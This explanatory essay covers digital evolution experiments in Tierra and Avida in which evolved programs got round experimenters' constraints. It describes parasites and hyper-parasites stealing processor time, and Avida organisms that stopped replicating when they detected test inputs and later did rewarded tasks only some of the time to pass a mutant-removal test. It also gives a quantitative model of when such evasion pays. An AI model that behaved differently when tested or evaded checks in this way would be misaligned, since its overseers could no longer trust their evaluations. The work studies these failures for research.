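# Digital evolution experiments in which evolved programs got round the experimenters' constraints

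## What digital evolution is and what counts as getting round a constraint

In digital evolution, programs or data in a computer evolve by variation, inheritance and selection. Biologists use it to follow a population over thousands of generations with a complete record of every ancestor. Engineers use it to breed solutions to practical problems. In several well-documented experiments, the evolved programs did what the experimenter had taken steps to prevent. Some survived tests that should have removed them, and others used resources they were not meant to have or scored highly on a task without doing it.

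### How selection changes a population

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles: individuals in a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring tend to resemble their parents in this respect. The philosopher of biology Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the process. It doesn't mention DNA or any other mechanism of inheritance, and Lewontin concluded that any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve.

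Selection is the change in a population's proportions that occurs when some variants leave more copies than others. For example, in a population of 10,000 self-copying programs, 100 might carry a chance change in the genome (the program's inherited sequence of instructions) that speeds up copying by 10%. For every 100 copies the ordinary variant leaves, the fast one leaves 110. The system deletes programs at random to hold the total at 10,000. The ratio of fast to ordinary programs starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. Ignoring random fluctuations, the fast variant makes up 2.6% of the population after 10 generations, about 10% after 25, 54% after 50 and more than 99% after 100, although no program speeds up during its own life.

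The effect requires all three conditions. If all 10,000 programs are identical, there is nothing to select. If the variants differ in ways that do not affect copying, their shares change only by chance. If the offspring of fast programs are no more likely than other offspring to be fast, the fast share stays near 1% however many copies the fast programs make. Scarcity is not required. In Lewontin's example, two bacterial strains grow in more broth than they can use, and selection still occurs if one divides sooner than the other.

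### Two ways of choosing the parents

Experiments differ in what determines which variants leave copies. In some, the experimenter writes a fitness function, a score that determines which variants the software copies. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from the field, compares this to horse breeding. To evolve a steady gait for a legged robot, for instance, an experimenter might measure how far each controller walks the robot before it falls, and breed from the ones that went furthest.

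The other kind has no target and no explicit score. Digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves and whose copies can differ from them, compete for memory and processor time. Those that copy themselves more successfully become more common. *Introduction to Digital Evolution*, an encyclopedia entry from the International Society for Artificial Life, offers a test for whether an organism really replicates itself: it must be possible for a mutation to leave it unable to replicate. A robot controller fails this test because it never had the ability to replicate; the surrounding software copies it.

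Researchers disagree about whether both kinds count as digital evolution. According to the encyclopedia entry, definitions rarely include score-driven algorithms, but Lehman and colleagues include them. One point in favour of the wider usage is that either kind can depart from the experimenter's intentions, whether these are expressed through a fitness function's score or through the rules of the world that self-copying organisms live in.

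### Tierra

Fully self-copying systems grew out of the computer viruses of the 1980s and Core War, a programming game in which programs competed for a computer's memory. Steen Rasmussen of Los Alamos National Laboratory added mutation to programs of this sort, but they kept overwriting their neighbours and the populations died. The biologist Thomas Ray, then at the University of Delaware, had more success with a system called Tierra. His paper *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) describes the aim as to "synthesize rather than simulate life". A Tierran organism is a short machine-language program, written in a set of 32 instructions, in a shared block of memory that holds 60,000 instructions. Ray started each run with a single hand-written ancestor, 80 instructions long, that could only copy itself. Processor time stands in for energy, memory stands in for living space, and random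 copying errors supply the variation. Ray thought pre-set fitness functions were too limiting, because organisms under them cannot find ways of exploiting one another that the designer never thought of. According to his later web page, *Tierra*, the only clearly defined criterion of fitness in the system is the ability to replicate.

### Avida and its rewards

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida at the California Institute of Technology in 1993 (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013, *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*). Their main addition to Ray's scheme was to let organisms gain extra processor time by performing computations. Avida has since become the most widely used software for this research, according to *Ontology for the Avida digital evolution platform*.

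An Avida organism has a circular genome, usually built from 26 possible instructions, and its own virtual processor to run it. To reproduce, it sets aside memory for a daughter, runs a loop that copies its genome one instruction at a time, and then executes an instruction that separates the two. In the best-known set-up, from *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues filled a grid of 3,600 cells with identical copies of an ancestor 50 instructions long. Only 15 of those instructions were involved in replication, and the rest were blanks. Copying errors, insertions and deletions produced about 0.225 mutations each time the ancestor replicated. Most mutations in Avida are harmful or have no effect, and a small fraction help. A newborn organism goes into a neighbouring cell or its parent's and kills whatever was there, so the population never grows.

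The tasks are logic operations on strings of 32 bits. An organism reads in numbers, processes them and writes out a result. If every bit of the result is right for one of nine functions, the organism runs faster from then on. *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators* (LaBar, Hintze and Adami, 2016) describes a version in which the gain in speed goes to the organism's descendants. The instruction set contains only one logic operator, "nand", which returns 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. Organisms have to build every other function out of it, and the reward doubles with each additional nand that a function needs at minimum.

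| Functions | Fewest nand operations | Execution speed multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR-NOT | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND-NOT | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU ("equals") | 5 | 32 |

Rewards for different functions multiply together, so an organism that performs all nine has a combined factor of 2 to the power 25, or about 33.5 million. Processor time also goes out in proportion to genome length, which stops long genomes from losing merely because they take longer to copy. The replication rate, the number of copies an organism makes per unit of time, is then proportional to

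genome length × product of rewards ÷ instructions executed per copy.

The ancestor performs no function and executes 189 instructions to make a copy, so its figure is 50 ÷ 189, or about 0.26. Suppose a mutant of the same length performs NOT and needs 200 instructions to make a copy because of the extra work. Its figure is 50 × 2 ÷ 200, or 0.50, so it replicates almost twice as fast. With that advantage, a variant at 1% of the population would pass half in eight generations, compared with about fifty for the 10% advantage in the earlier example.

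These rewards put Avida somewhere between the two kinds of experiment. The investigator picks the tasks and their value, much as a breeder would, but does not set any organism's replication rate. *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms* states that the rates result from genomes running in their environment. An organism that computes EQU perfectly but has a broken copying loop leaves no descendants. The choice of rewards still matters a great deal. Lenski and colleagues found that EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all nine functions were rewarded, and in none of 50 when only EQU was, because selection then had no simpler function to favour.

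### Instances of evolution or simulations of it

People who work with these systems tend to insist that they are not simulating evolution. LaBar and colleagues argue that Avida is an instance of Darwinian evolution because its populations meet the conditions for it, which are heredity, variation and differences in fitness. *Introduction to Digital Evolution* adds that nobody says evolution in plants simulates evolution in animals, although the two work with different material.

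Adami gives a fuller argument in *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life*. A computer that solves the equations for a wave does not contain a wave. But if a programmer made neighbouring memory locations act on one another like springs, a disturbance would really travel through the memory. Adami holds that self-copying programs are like the second case, because they occupy physical memory and replicate in it. On this view, the programs are real although their world is simulated, much as bacteria in a Petri dish are real although their home is artificial.

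Adami also puts such programs on an equal footing with the microbes in a human nose, a much stronger claim than the point about evolution requires. *Models, simulations, instantiations, and evidence* (2007) makes the more measured claim that Tierra and Avida simulate organic evolution in one sense and are instances of evolution in another, and that the context determines which sense is relevant. That seems right. What happens in Avida is direct evidence about how selection affects a population of self-copying programs under rules that somebody wrote, but only indirect evidence about bacteria, whose chemistry and surroundings are nothing like Avida's, as Lenski and colleagues acknowledge.

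### Four kinds of constraint

A constraint is any rule, test, limit or barrier that an experimenter sets up to prevent an outcome. Digital evolution experiments use four main kinds.

The most direct constraint is a rule that deletes programs. Tierra's operating system starts deleting programs when memory fills up, and an experimenter can also write a rule that deletes programs with a particular trait. Such a rule depends on correctly detecting which programs have the trait.

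A score can also act as a constraint, by keeping candidates that do the task badly from becoming parents. Fitness functions are constraints of this kind, and so, more loosely, are Avida's task rewards. How well such a constraint works depends on whether the score measures what the experimenter cares about, and it may measure only something that usually goes along with it.

Other constraints limit resources, and they work only to the extent that the system counts every use. Tierra gives each organism a small slice of processor time in turn. Avida caps the population at the number of cells in its grid. It also rewards each function only once in an organism's lifetime, so an organism cannot gain more processor time by repeatedly computing NOT.

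The last kind is a barrier, either around a piece of memory or around the whole machine. A Tierran organism can write only in memory that the system has allocated to it. Tierra itself runs on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, whose programs are only data to the real computer. Ray chose this design partly for safety. Organisms written in real machine code might evolve into something like a virus that is hard to eradicate because its genome keeps changing. On a virtual machine, he wrote, they are no more of a threat than the text file of a word processor. He also suspected that the danger might never arise, because almost any random change to real machine code breaks the program, so evolution might not get started.

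### Circumvention, bugs and escape

Circumvention is the spread of variants that meet or avoid a constraint as implemented but still produce the outcome it was meant to prevent. Suppose an experimenter wants to stop fast-copying programs from filling the memory, and has the system delete any program that makes an eleventh copy of itself. A mutant then appears that makes ten copies in half the usual time and stops, so the system never deletes it. Its descendants do the same and soon fill the memory.

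Under this definition, circumvention requires variants to spread, so a single mutant that evades a test but leaves no offspring does not qualify. It also depends on what the experimenter meant to prevent, which cannot be determined from the code alone. Without some record of that aim, circumvention cannot be distinguished from ordinary adaptation.

A circumvention differs from a bug, which is a fault in the experimenter's code that exists whether or not anything evolves. The rule in the example has no bug. It counts to eleven correctly and deletes when it should, but the experimenter was wrong to think that counting copies would hold a lineage back. If the counter had accidentally reset whenever a program moved, and programs that moved a lot had spread as a result, there would have been both a bug and a circumvention that exploited it. Lehman and colleagues similarly distinguish, in their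 collection, between scores that reward the wrong thing and software faults that evolution exploits. Many bugs lead to no circumvention; one that deletes programs at random, for example, only wastes computing time.

Escape is a specific kind of circumvention, in which evolving programs get past the barrier around the system built for them and run or spread outside it. Containment means keeping them inside. A Tierran organism could get round every rule in its world without escaping, because it would still be a string of data that the real processor never executes as a program of its own.

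A person who sets out to defeat a rule acts with intent, a state of mind that represents an outcome and guides behaviour towards it. Can selection take the place of intent in defeating a constraint when no single program in the population has a goal? If it can for some constraints, where does the comparison fail?

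## Tierra: parasites, the killing rule, and evolution with mutation switched off

Tierra's self-copying programs had no task, and much of what evolved was ways of using one another. Ray describes parasites, organisms that resisted them, parasites of the parasites, and groups whose members could copy themselves only when next to one another. These organisms relied on access that the design allowed, and Ray reports no case of one writing to protected memory.

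### Memory, labels and processor time

An organism can write only to the block of memory it was born in and to a second block that it can request, where it builds its daughter. Ray compares this protection to a cell membrane and calls it "semi-permeable" because other organisms can read and run the code inside but can't write over it.

Each organism also has its own virtual processor. It has an instruction pointer, which holds the address of the next instruction to run, and a few registers, which store numbers such as addresses and lengths. The pointer normally moves forward one instruction at a time, but some instructions make it jump.

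In most machine languages a jump goes to a numerical address. Ray used patterns instead, an idea he took from the way molecules with complementary shapes find each other. Two of Tierra's 32 instructions do nothing when run, and serve as the digits 0 and 1 in labels, which Ray calls templates. When the digits 0001 follow a jump instruction, the system searches outwards in both directions, beyond the organism's own boundary if necessary, for the nearest 1110, the complementary label, and moves the instruction pointer there. If it finds no match within a set distance, usually 200 to 400 instructions, it records an error and ignores the jump.

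The hand-written ancestor measures itself using two labels, 1111 at its beginning and 1110 at its end. It finds both, subtracts one address from the other to get its length of 80 instructions, and requests that much memory. Then it calls its copying code, which begins with the label 1100 and copies the genome into the new memory one instruction at a time. Finally, a divide instruction gives the daughter its own processor and ends the mother's write access to the daughter's memory. The mother executes 839 instructions to make the first copy and 813 for each later one, because it doesn't measure itself again.

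Ray could set how long each organism's turn on the real processor lasted. Turns of equal length favour short genomes, because they take fewer steps to copy. Turns proportional to an organism's size favour neither short genomes nor long ones, and turns that increase more than proportionally with size favour long ones. In one run of this last kind, genomes grew past 23,000 instructions.

Variation comes mainly from random bit flips. Ray usually set these at one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, plus one somewhere in memory for every 10,000 steps. At those rates, roughly 3% to 8% of the ancestor's daughters carry a copying error. Instructions also occasionally execute incorrectly, for instance by adding two instead of one.

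### The reaper

Within about 400,000 steps the ancestor has some 375 living descendants, and they and their unfinished daughters fill about 80% of the memory. At that level the system starts running its deletion routine, which Ray calls the reaper. It always kills the organism at the top of a queue. Newborns join at the bottom and move up as those above them die. An organism also moves up a place each time it runs an instruction that fails, unless the one above it has made more errors. It moves down a place when it successfully runs either of two instructions that are hard to run without an error, unless it has made more errors than the one below.

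Old or error-prone organisms therefore tend to die first. A killed organism loses its allocated memory and its turns on the processor, but the system doesn't erase its code. That leftover code may have mattered later, when Ray tried to stop evolution.

The killing rule doesn't depend on how an organism gets copied, so one that uses another organism's code is as safe in the queue as one that uses its own, provided that it makes no errors. It seems that a lineage could exploit the rule by running the two difficult instructions more often than copying requires, which would keep moving it away from the top of the queue. Ray's results include no lineage that did this.

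*A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology* (Ray, 1995) lists several killing rules that other designers chose. In Gray's system, each program could try to reproduce six times and then died, a rule similar to the limit on copies imagined earlier. Skipper added an instruction that killed any program that ran it. Ray points out that this gave an advantage to programs that carried the instruction and got others to run it, but never ran it themselves.

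### The first parasite

Ray traces one parasite to a single flipped bit in instruction 42 of the ancestor, counting from zero. Instruction 42 is the third digit of the label 1100, which marks the start of the copying code. The flip changes the label to 1110, the pattern that marks the organism's end. When the mutant measures itself, it uses this false end marker and calculates its length as 45. It then requests memory for 45 instructions and copies instructions 0 to 44 into it. The working part of the copying code comes after instruction 44, so the daughter doesn't get it.

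Ray doesn't say so explicitly, but the mutant mother must already be using a neighbour's copying code, because its own no longer has the right label. The daughter, which Ray named 0045aaa, inherits the altered label along with everything else before instruction 45. It therefore also measures itself as 45 instructions long, and so do its descendants.

0045aaa cannot reproduce on its own. Its call for the label 1100 has no match in its own genome, but if an ancestor-like organism lies within the search distance, the pointer goes to that organism's copying code. This code copies whatever the registers point to, and the registers, which belong to the parasite's processor, hold the parasite's address and length. The host's instructions therefore copy the parasite's genome into memory that the parasite owns, and the pointer then returns to the parasite.

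*Tierra.doc 17-3-98 documentation for the Tierra Simulator* (Ray, 1998), the software's manual, includes a debugger display that shows this happening. The parasite's code begins at address 12,595, but its pointer is at 12,572, which is 23 instructions earlier and inside another organism. The registers show that seven of the parasite's 45 instructions remain to be copied. The manual also includes a log from a run that began with a single ancestor. Shortly after four million steps, or about ten generations, there were 14 adult copies of 0045aaa. The population had almost 900 births per million steps, so one particular bit flip would not take long to appear.

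The parasite broke no rule, because it wrote only in its own memory and the system allowed it to run the host's code. It also did not defeat Ray's purpose, since he had wanted organisms to find ways of exploiting one another, so it does not count as circumvention. If Ray had intended the membrane to make each organism depend on its own code, the same events would have counted, because the membrane did not stop organisms from running one another's code.

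With turns of equal length, the parasite 0045aaa has an advantage over its host because it has fewer instructions to copy. But as parasites multiply and hosts become scarce, more and more parasites have no copying code within reach. Their calls fail, the errors push them up the reaper's queue, and they die. The hosts then recover, and the two populations rise and fall like those of predators and prey. The reaper thus keeps parasites in check without testing for parasitism, but only once they have used up most of their hosts.

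### Immunity, and a parasite that overcame it

Some organisms 79 instructions long resisted the parasite, 0045aaa. To test one of them, 0079aab, Ray put a copy on each side of a single parasite. The parasite reproduced a little and soon died out. When he used the ancestor instead, host and parasite coexisted indefinitely. In runs left to evolve freely, 79-instruction organisms sometimes dominated for long periods while parasites kept appearing and failing to spread. Ray doesn't explain how the resistance worked.

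Parasites 51 instructions long occasionally got past it. One of them, 0051aao, comes directly from 0045aaa by a single change that replaced instruction 39 with seven instructions of unknown origin. In Ray's test it settled into a stable cycle with 0079aab. Tierra names the genotypes of each length in order of appearance, so 0051aao was the fifteenth recorded at length 51. Ray also tested the first fourteen, 0051aaa to 0051aan, and none could invade.

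The successful fifteenth genotype was one step from 0045aaa, so none of the fourteen that failed were among its ancestors and it could not have inherited anything from them. Ray's test shows that most parasites of this length lacked whatever was needed, and that one of them happened to have it.

Ray writes that 0051aao had evolved some way to "circumvent" the immunity. The word fits, but the parasite got round a defence that another organism had evolved, not one that an experimenter had imposed.

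In a billion-step run that Ray analysed in 1995, parasites disappeared for some stretches and then returned. He thinks they disappeared when hosts evolved defences, and came back when a parasite breached those defences or the hosts lost them. Hosts can easily lose a defence when parasites are absent, because selection no longer favours it. Nine of the ten genotypes that reached at least a fifth of the population at some point in that run were parasites. In other runs with higher mutation rates, parasites generally died out by about the halfway point. Genomes in those runs became short and efficient more quickly, and Ray suggests that interactions between organisms evolve less easily after that.

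### Hyper-parasites, social forms and cheaters

Because any organism can run any other's code, a parasite has to run code that its host's lineage can change. Hyper-parasites had changes that exploited this. Ray's example, 0080gai, is as long as the ancestor and differs from it in 19 instructions. In the first of the two changes that matter, the copying code jumps into the hyper-parasite's own reproduction loop instead of sending the pointer back to whichever organism called it. In the second, the hyper-parasite measures itself again after every copy, which the ancestor never did.

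When a parasite calls the hyper-parasite's copying code, its instruction pointer passes into the hyper-parasite's measuring code instead of returning to the parasite. The measuring code loads the hyper-parasite's address and length into the registers of the parasite's processor, which from then on copies the hyper-parasite. Ray's 1995 report describes the hyper-parasite as having recruited a processor stolen from the parasite.

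This step in the arms race comes closest to getting round a limit on resources. The system allocates processor time to each organism, and the parasite still gets its turns, but those turns are now spent copying a different genome. If the turns had been meant to limit each genome to what its own processor produced, they would have failed even though the system allocated time correctly. Ray gives no sign of having had that aim. He introduced the turns so that one real processor could simulate many running at once.

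A later organism, 0072etq, obtained extra time in some other way. Ray reports that it had doubled its share of the common pool, which took three extra steps in each pass through its copying loop. It had also evolved a trick that programmers call unrolling the loop. The ancestor's loop checks whether it has finished after copying each instruction, but the evolved loop copies three instructions between checks, so it spends less time on checking. It takes 18 steps to copy three instructions, or six per instruction, compared with ten for the ancestor. The doubled share of time makes that equivalent to three. The doubled share is more like a circumvention than the unrolled loop, which is an ordinary gain in efficiency, but again, calling it one would require evidence that Ray meant to hold organisms to a particular share.

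Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction, leaving populations of closely related organisms in which social forms then became common. One of these, 0061acg, is 61 instructions long and can reproduce only next to others like it. To measure itself, it must jump back to its beginning, but the label it searches for is at the end of its genome. If a similar organism lies just before it in memory, the search finds the label at the end of that neighbour, and the instruction pointer runs off the neighbour's end into the beginning of the first organism.

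Ray thinks the benefit was a shorter genome. The social forms are 24% shorter than the ancestor, partly because their labels have three digits instead of four. Three digits allow only eight different labels, and sharing jumps with neighbours makes it easier to manage with so few.

Sharing a pointer also lets cheaters such as 0027aab, only 27 instructions long, intercept it as it passes between two organisms. The cheater's code loads the cheater's own address and length into the registers, then sends the pointer to the social organism just after the measuring code, so that nothing corrects the registers. The social organism's processor then copies the cheater.

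"They kept coming up with ways to exploit each other," Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger. The organisms did this without any ingenuity. The first parasite began with one wrong bit, and its line continued only because code it could use happened to be within reach. Ray (1992) writes that the whole arms race lasted a billion steps.

All of these forms relied on being allowed to run other organisms' code. Forbidding this would have prevented them, but also most of what Ray had built Tierra to observe.

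### Limits on memory and size

Organisms in Tierra calculate their own length, and the system accepts the result as given. In one run, organisms evolved that had no label at their end. They found the label at their beginning and another in the middle, subtracted one position from the other to get half their length, and doubled it. They reproduced without difficulty, since Ray had made no rule requiring organisms to measure themselves as the ancestor did.

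Ray added limits to deal with other mutants that produced worthless results. A mutant that requested the entire memory would set off a massive round of killing by the reaper to make room, so the system refuses any request above a set multiple of the mother's size, such as three times. Some mutants tended to produce large numbers of tiny daughters, so the system also refuses to let an organism divide if the daughter is below a minimum size, such as eight instructions. Before dividing, the mother must also copy a minimum number of instructions into the daughter, such as 70% of its own length, because mutants would otherwise produce large numbers of empty daughters.

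These mutants broke no rule either, since the limits came afterwards. Unlike the parasites, a mutant that produces only empty daughters starts no lineage, because an empty daughter inherits no genome and has no descendants. Such a mutant can take up memory, but selection cannot improve on what it does. The parasites were short too, but their daughters inherited everything needed to do the same.

To enforce the limit on empty daughters, the system counts how many instructions the mother copies but doesn't check where they go, so a mother could write all of them to the same spot and still be allowed to divide. None of the organisms Ray describes did this, and it is hard to see how it would have helped them, since the daughter would still be almost empty.

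### Evolution at zero mutation

Ray also wanted to watch existing types compete without new ones appearing, so he set the mutation rate to zero. When parasites were present, evolution continued anyway, because they scrambled genomes as they reproduced, moving pieces of code from one organism to another.

Ray had not worked out exactly how this happened. He suspected that parasites did not distinguish living code from dead code or from the code of half-built daughters. If so, the reaper was partly responsible because it left dead code in memory, where a search for a label could end in a dead organism's code. He also found that once a population had become complex enough, it could evolve without the occasional misfiring of instructions, because the rearrangements alone supplied enough variety.

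His remedy was to require organisms to breed true. With this setting on, the system cancels any division in which the daughter's genome differs from the mother's, whether a bit flip or a parasite caused the change.

This case has the best claim of any in Tierra to be a circumvention. Ray's aim is on record, and the outcome he meant to prevent occurred even though his measure worked as written. Setting the mutation rate to zero did stop random bit flips. The mistake was to treat bit flips as the only source of heritable differences. Lewontin's conditions require variation, which can come from any source.

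Still, this is a modest example, because the parasites spread by being short and using their hosts' code, and scrambled genomes only as a side effect. Nothing in Ray's account suggests that selection favoured scrambling, or that scrambling became more common after he turned mutation off. A constraint can evidently fail even when no organism benefits from the failure.

Once the organisms bred true, no new genotypes appeared, but selection among the existing ones continued. Ray had therefore stopped only part of evolution, if evolution includes any change in the proportions of heritable types. In one experiment without parasites, he started with hosts of 20 different sizes, and after 30 million steps only the eight smallest remained. When he repeated the experiment with the parasite 0045aaa added, 16 sizes survived, including the parasite's. In another test, an organism of length 89 that needed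 about 40% more steps than normal to copy itself competed with one of length 79 and died out within a million steps.

### The communities that died

Too much change can be as serious a problem as too little. Ray reports two populations that died out after long runs. In one, a chaotic period left only a few organisms that could reproduce, and their offspring were sterile. When the last fertile organism died, presumably from accumulated mutations, nothing in the memory could copy itself.

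Genomes in both runs had become about ten times longer, but Ray had not changed the mutation rate. If each instruction has a probability *u* of being altered during copying, a genome of length *L* is copied without error with probability (1 − *u*) to the power *L*. At one error per 1,000 instructions, that is 92% for the 80-instruction ancestor and 25% for a genome of 1,400. At one error per 2,500, the figures are 97% and 57%. Background bit flips lower these odds further, because a long genome also takes longer to copy. Both populations died shortly after the most common lengths had moved from the 400s to between 700 and 1,400. Ray thinks that probably no genome of this size could breed true, and that the genomes may have "melted".

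A third population died abruptly when the mutation rate rose to a high level. The same explanation fits, since raising *u* has much the same effect as raising *L*.

In the two long runs, a change that had spread through the population eventually made reliable copying impossible. The reaper did not cause these deaths, and no organism got round a rule. Selection could not act on the danger in advance, because it responds only to current differences in how many copies organisms leave. A person trying to keep the population going could have foreseen the problem and lowered the mutation rate.

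For his 1995 report, Ray compared eight mutation rates, each half the one before. At the two highest, mutation affected every organism or every second organism in each generation, and populations often died out, although some lasted the full 500 million steps. The next rate down, one organism in four, shortened genomes fastest without putting the population at risk. At the five lower rates, genomes shortened more slowly with each halving.

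## Avida: organisms that stopped replicating when they were tested

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, wanted to let organisms mutate without replicating faster, whereas Ray had tried to stop new types from appearing. Ofria's software tested each mutant and removed it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway, and after he repaired the test they kept rising in a different way. The fullest account is by Lehman and colleagues, including Ofria.

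### Why replication rates had to stay constant

Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. Replicating faster helps, but so does robustness, which means that many of the possible mutations do no harm. Ofria, Adami and Collier, in *Selective Pressures on Genomes in Molecular Evolution*, combine the two in one formula. An organism passes on working copies of its genome at a rate of

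*w* × (1 − *R* + *νR*) to the power *L*.

Here *w* is the replication rate, *R* is the probability of miscopying each instruction, *L* is the number of instructions, and *ν* is the share of mutations that leave the replication rate unchanged. The term with the exponent *L* is the probability that a daughter has no mutations or only harmless ones.

For example, two organisms might each be 100 instructions long. One replicates 1.5 times as fast as the other, but only 20% of its possible mutations are harmless, compared with 60% for the slower one. If 0.5% of copied instructions contain an error, the formula gives 1.00 for the fast organism and 0.82 for the slow one. At an error rate of 1.5%, it gives 0.45 and 0.55, so the slower organism outcompetes the faster one. Wilke and Adami (2003) note that a population can raise its average fitness in this way even while individual replication rates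 fall.

In an ordinary Avida run, replication rate and robustness change together. An organism that starts to perform NOT doubles its speed, which can outweigh a difference in robustness. New tasks also tend to make genomes less robust. When Ofria and colleagues fixed genomes at 100 instructions, the share of harmless mutations slowly fell as the populations evolved, because instructions that had done nothing became part of a task. To see the effect of robustness more directly, Ofria wanted to keep replication rates constant.

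### How the test worked

Avida includes a test environment that runs one organism on its own without affecting the population. Ofria and Wilke explain in *Avida*, a chapter about the software, that the test environment executes the organism's instructions until the organism produces a viable offspring or reaches a time limit. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever finish (the halting problem), so the software must stop the test at some point and treat the organism as dead.

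Ofria set the system to pause whenever a mutation occurred and measure the mutant's replication rate in isolation. The system removed the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent and otherwise left it in the population. The checking had to be automatic because, by Ofria and Wilke's figures, a desktop computer of the time could take 10,000 organisms through 20,000 generations in a day, or about 200 million births.

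The rule allowed harmful mutations, because robustness depends on how much harm mutations do. It also exempted exact copies from testing, presumably because a copy with the same genome as its parent shouldn't be any faster.

Interventions like this are part of the appeal of digital evolution. Ofria and Wilke mention an experiment that reversed every neutral mutation and left the helpful and harmful ones in place, which would be impossible with bacteria. The International Society for Artificial Life (ISAL) describes another in which researchers killed organisms that had evolved certain intermediate steps towards a trait, to find out whether the trait depended on those steps. These methods all rely on the software to classify each mutant correctly.

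Ofria and Wilke say that the test environment doesn't reproduce limited supplies of resources well and leaves out interactions between organisms, but that it works remarkably well in most circumstances. In Ofria's experiment, the problem came from the numbers he gave the organisms to process.

### Organisms that did nothing on the test inputs

At first, replication rates stayed constant, as Ofria expected, but later they began to rise. He eventually realised that the test environment had been giving every organism the same inputs, while the inputs in the main population were random.

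Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test inputs. An organism that produced no offspring before the time limit appeared to be dead. Its measured replication rate was therefore no higher than its parent's, and the system left it in the population. There it received different numbers as inputs, performed its tasks and replicated faster than its parent.

The fixed inputs were a very reliable cue that an organism was being tested. If the inputs were 32 bits long, as in later versions of Avida, a random number would match a particular test number only about once in 4.3 billion times. An organism that stopped replicating only when it received that number would therefore almost never stop outside the test.

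Ofria never published the genomes, so it is unknown how the organisms distinguished the test inputs from others. Avida's instructions can compare stored numbers and skip or repeat code depending on the result. A mutation could therefore have made copying depend on a comparison that happened to fail on the test inputs, without checking for an exact number. Such a mutant would also fail to copy itself in the population whenever its inputs gave the same result, so selection would favour versions that stopped copying on fewer inputs besides the test ones.

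Other Avida experiments make this kind of response plausible. According to ISAL, some organisms that evolved in changing environments sensed which environment they were in and ran different code accordingly. In Ofria's experiment, the test was in effect a second environment, and every mutant passed through it. Organisms that halted only under certain conditions also evolved in experiments published in 2026.

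The rule may also have protected the response once it had evolved. Lehman and colleagues don't say where the parent's replication rate came from, but if it also came from the test, a parent that stopped replicating there had a recorded rate of zero. The system would then remove any mutant daughter that replicated in the test, however slowly, because it would count as faster than its parent.

Ofria could have had the system remove mutants that appeared dead as well. This would probably have done the study little harm, since an organism that really can't replicate leaves no descendants. But it would not have caught organisms that skipped only their newest task during the test and replicated at their parent's rate.

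This is a clear case of circumvention. Ofria's aim is documented, the system removed every mutant that it measured as faster, and faster organisms still spread. He was wrong to assume that an organism would replicate at the same rate in the test as in the population. Lehman and colleagues therefore group the case with badly specified measures, not software bugs. Selection favoured the evasion itself, because among organisms with a useful new mutation, only those that stopped replicating during the test survived it, whereas the Tierran parasites kept evolution going at zero mutation only as a side effect. Whether this "playing dead" amounts to deception is a separate question.

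### Random inputs and a second way round

Ofria next changed the test so that its inputs came from the same random distribution as those in the population, and organisms could no longer use the inputs to tell whether they were being tested. This helped, but replication rates continued to improve.

The organisms now performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time. Lehman and colleagues give the example of an organism that has a 50% chance of doing a task. If it doesn't do the task during the test, it appears no faster than its parent and survives. In the population it will sometimes do the task, and it then replicates faster.

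The randomness probably came from the inputs, since Avida's standard instructions do the same thing each time they run on the same numbers. A program could, for instance, perform the task only when the first number it reads is larger than the second. With random inputs, that would happen about half the time.

Unlike the first response, this one could mislead the test even if the test perfectly reproduced the population's ordinary conditions, because each mutant's behaviour varied and the test measured it only once.

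### A model of doing the task only sometimes

A simple model shows when this pays. It is an illustration and not Ofria's own analysis. Suppose that an organism does the task with probability *p*, independently in the test and in each later round of replication. Doing the task multiplies its replication rate by *b*, so on average it replicates 1 + *p*(*b* − 1) times as fast as its parent. A share *u* of births carry a mutation, and the system tests only those. It removes any organism that does the task during the test, which comes to a share *up* of all births. The variant gains on its parent when

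[1 + *p*(*b* − 1)](1 − *up*) > 1.

For example, a variant that does the task half the time (*p* = 0.5) and doubles its speed when it does (*b* = 2) replicates on average 1.5 times as fast as its parent. If one birth in five carries a mutation (*u* = 0.2), the system removes 10% of the variant's offspring. Its net replication rate is then 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 times its parent's, so it spreads. If the system tests every birth (*u* = 1), it removes half of the offspring, the net rate falls to 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the variant dies out. The variant breaks even at *u* = 2/3.

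The table gives the result for other values. Its middle three rows use copying error rates of 0.5%, 1.0% and 1.5% per instruction, the same rates as in Ofria and colleagues' experiments with 100-instruction genomes.

| Share of births tested (*u*) | Task doubles speed (*b* = 2) | Task quadruples speed (*b* = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.35 | 2.25 |
| 0.39 | 1.20 | 2.01 |
| 0.63 | 1.02 | 1.71 |
| 0.78 | 0.92 | 1.53 |
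| 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

*Growth relative to the parent for an organism that does the task half the time. Values above 1 mean that it spreads.*

Only a mutation can make an organism faster than its parent, so testing only mutants would stop all improvement if the test were always right. But when the test wrongly passes a faster mutant, the mutant's exact copies inherit its genome and are never tested. One such error can therefore start a lineage in which most births escape testing.

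The model also shows why it mattered that organisms did the task only some of the time. The first organism of any new type is a mutant, so the system tests it, and one that always does the task always fails. One that does the task half the time has an even chance of passing. With *u* = 0.2 and *b* = 2, a type that always did the task would have a growth figure of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, higher than the 1.35 for a type that did it half the time, but it could never become established.

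Testing every birth would not necessarily have solved the problem. It stops any variant whose task at most doubles its speed, whatever the value of *p*. With larger rewards, some variants still gain. In the standard Avida set-up, AND quadruples an organism's speed, and an organism that performed it half the time would grow 1.25 times as fast as its parent even if half its offspring were removed. For EQU, which multiplies speed by 32, the figure is 8.25. The value of *p* that gives the fastest growth when the system tests every birth is

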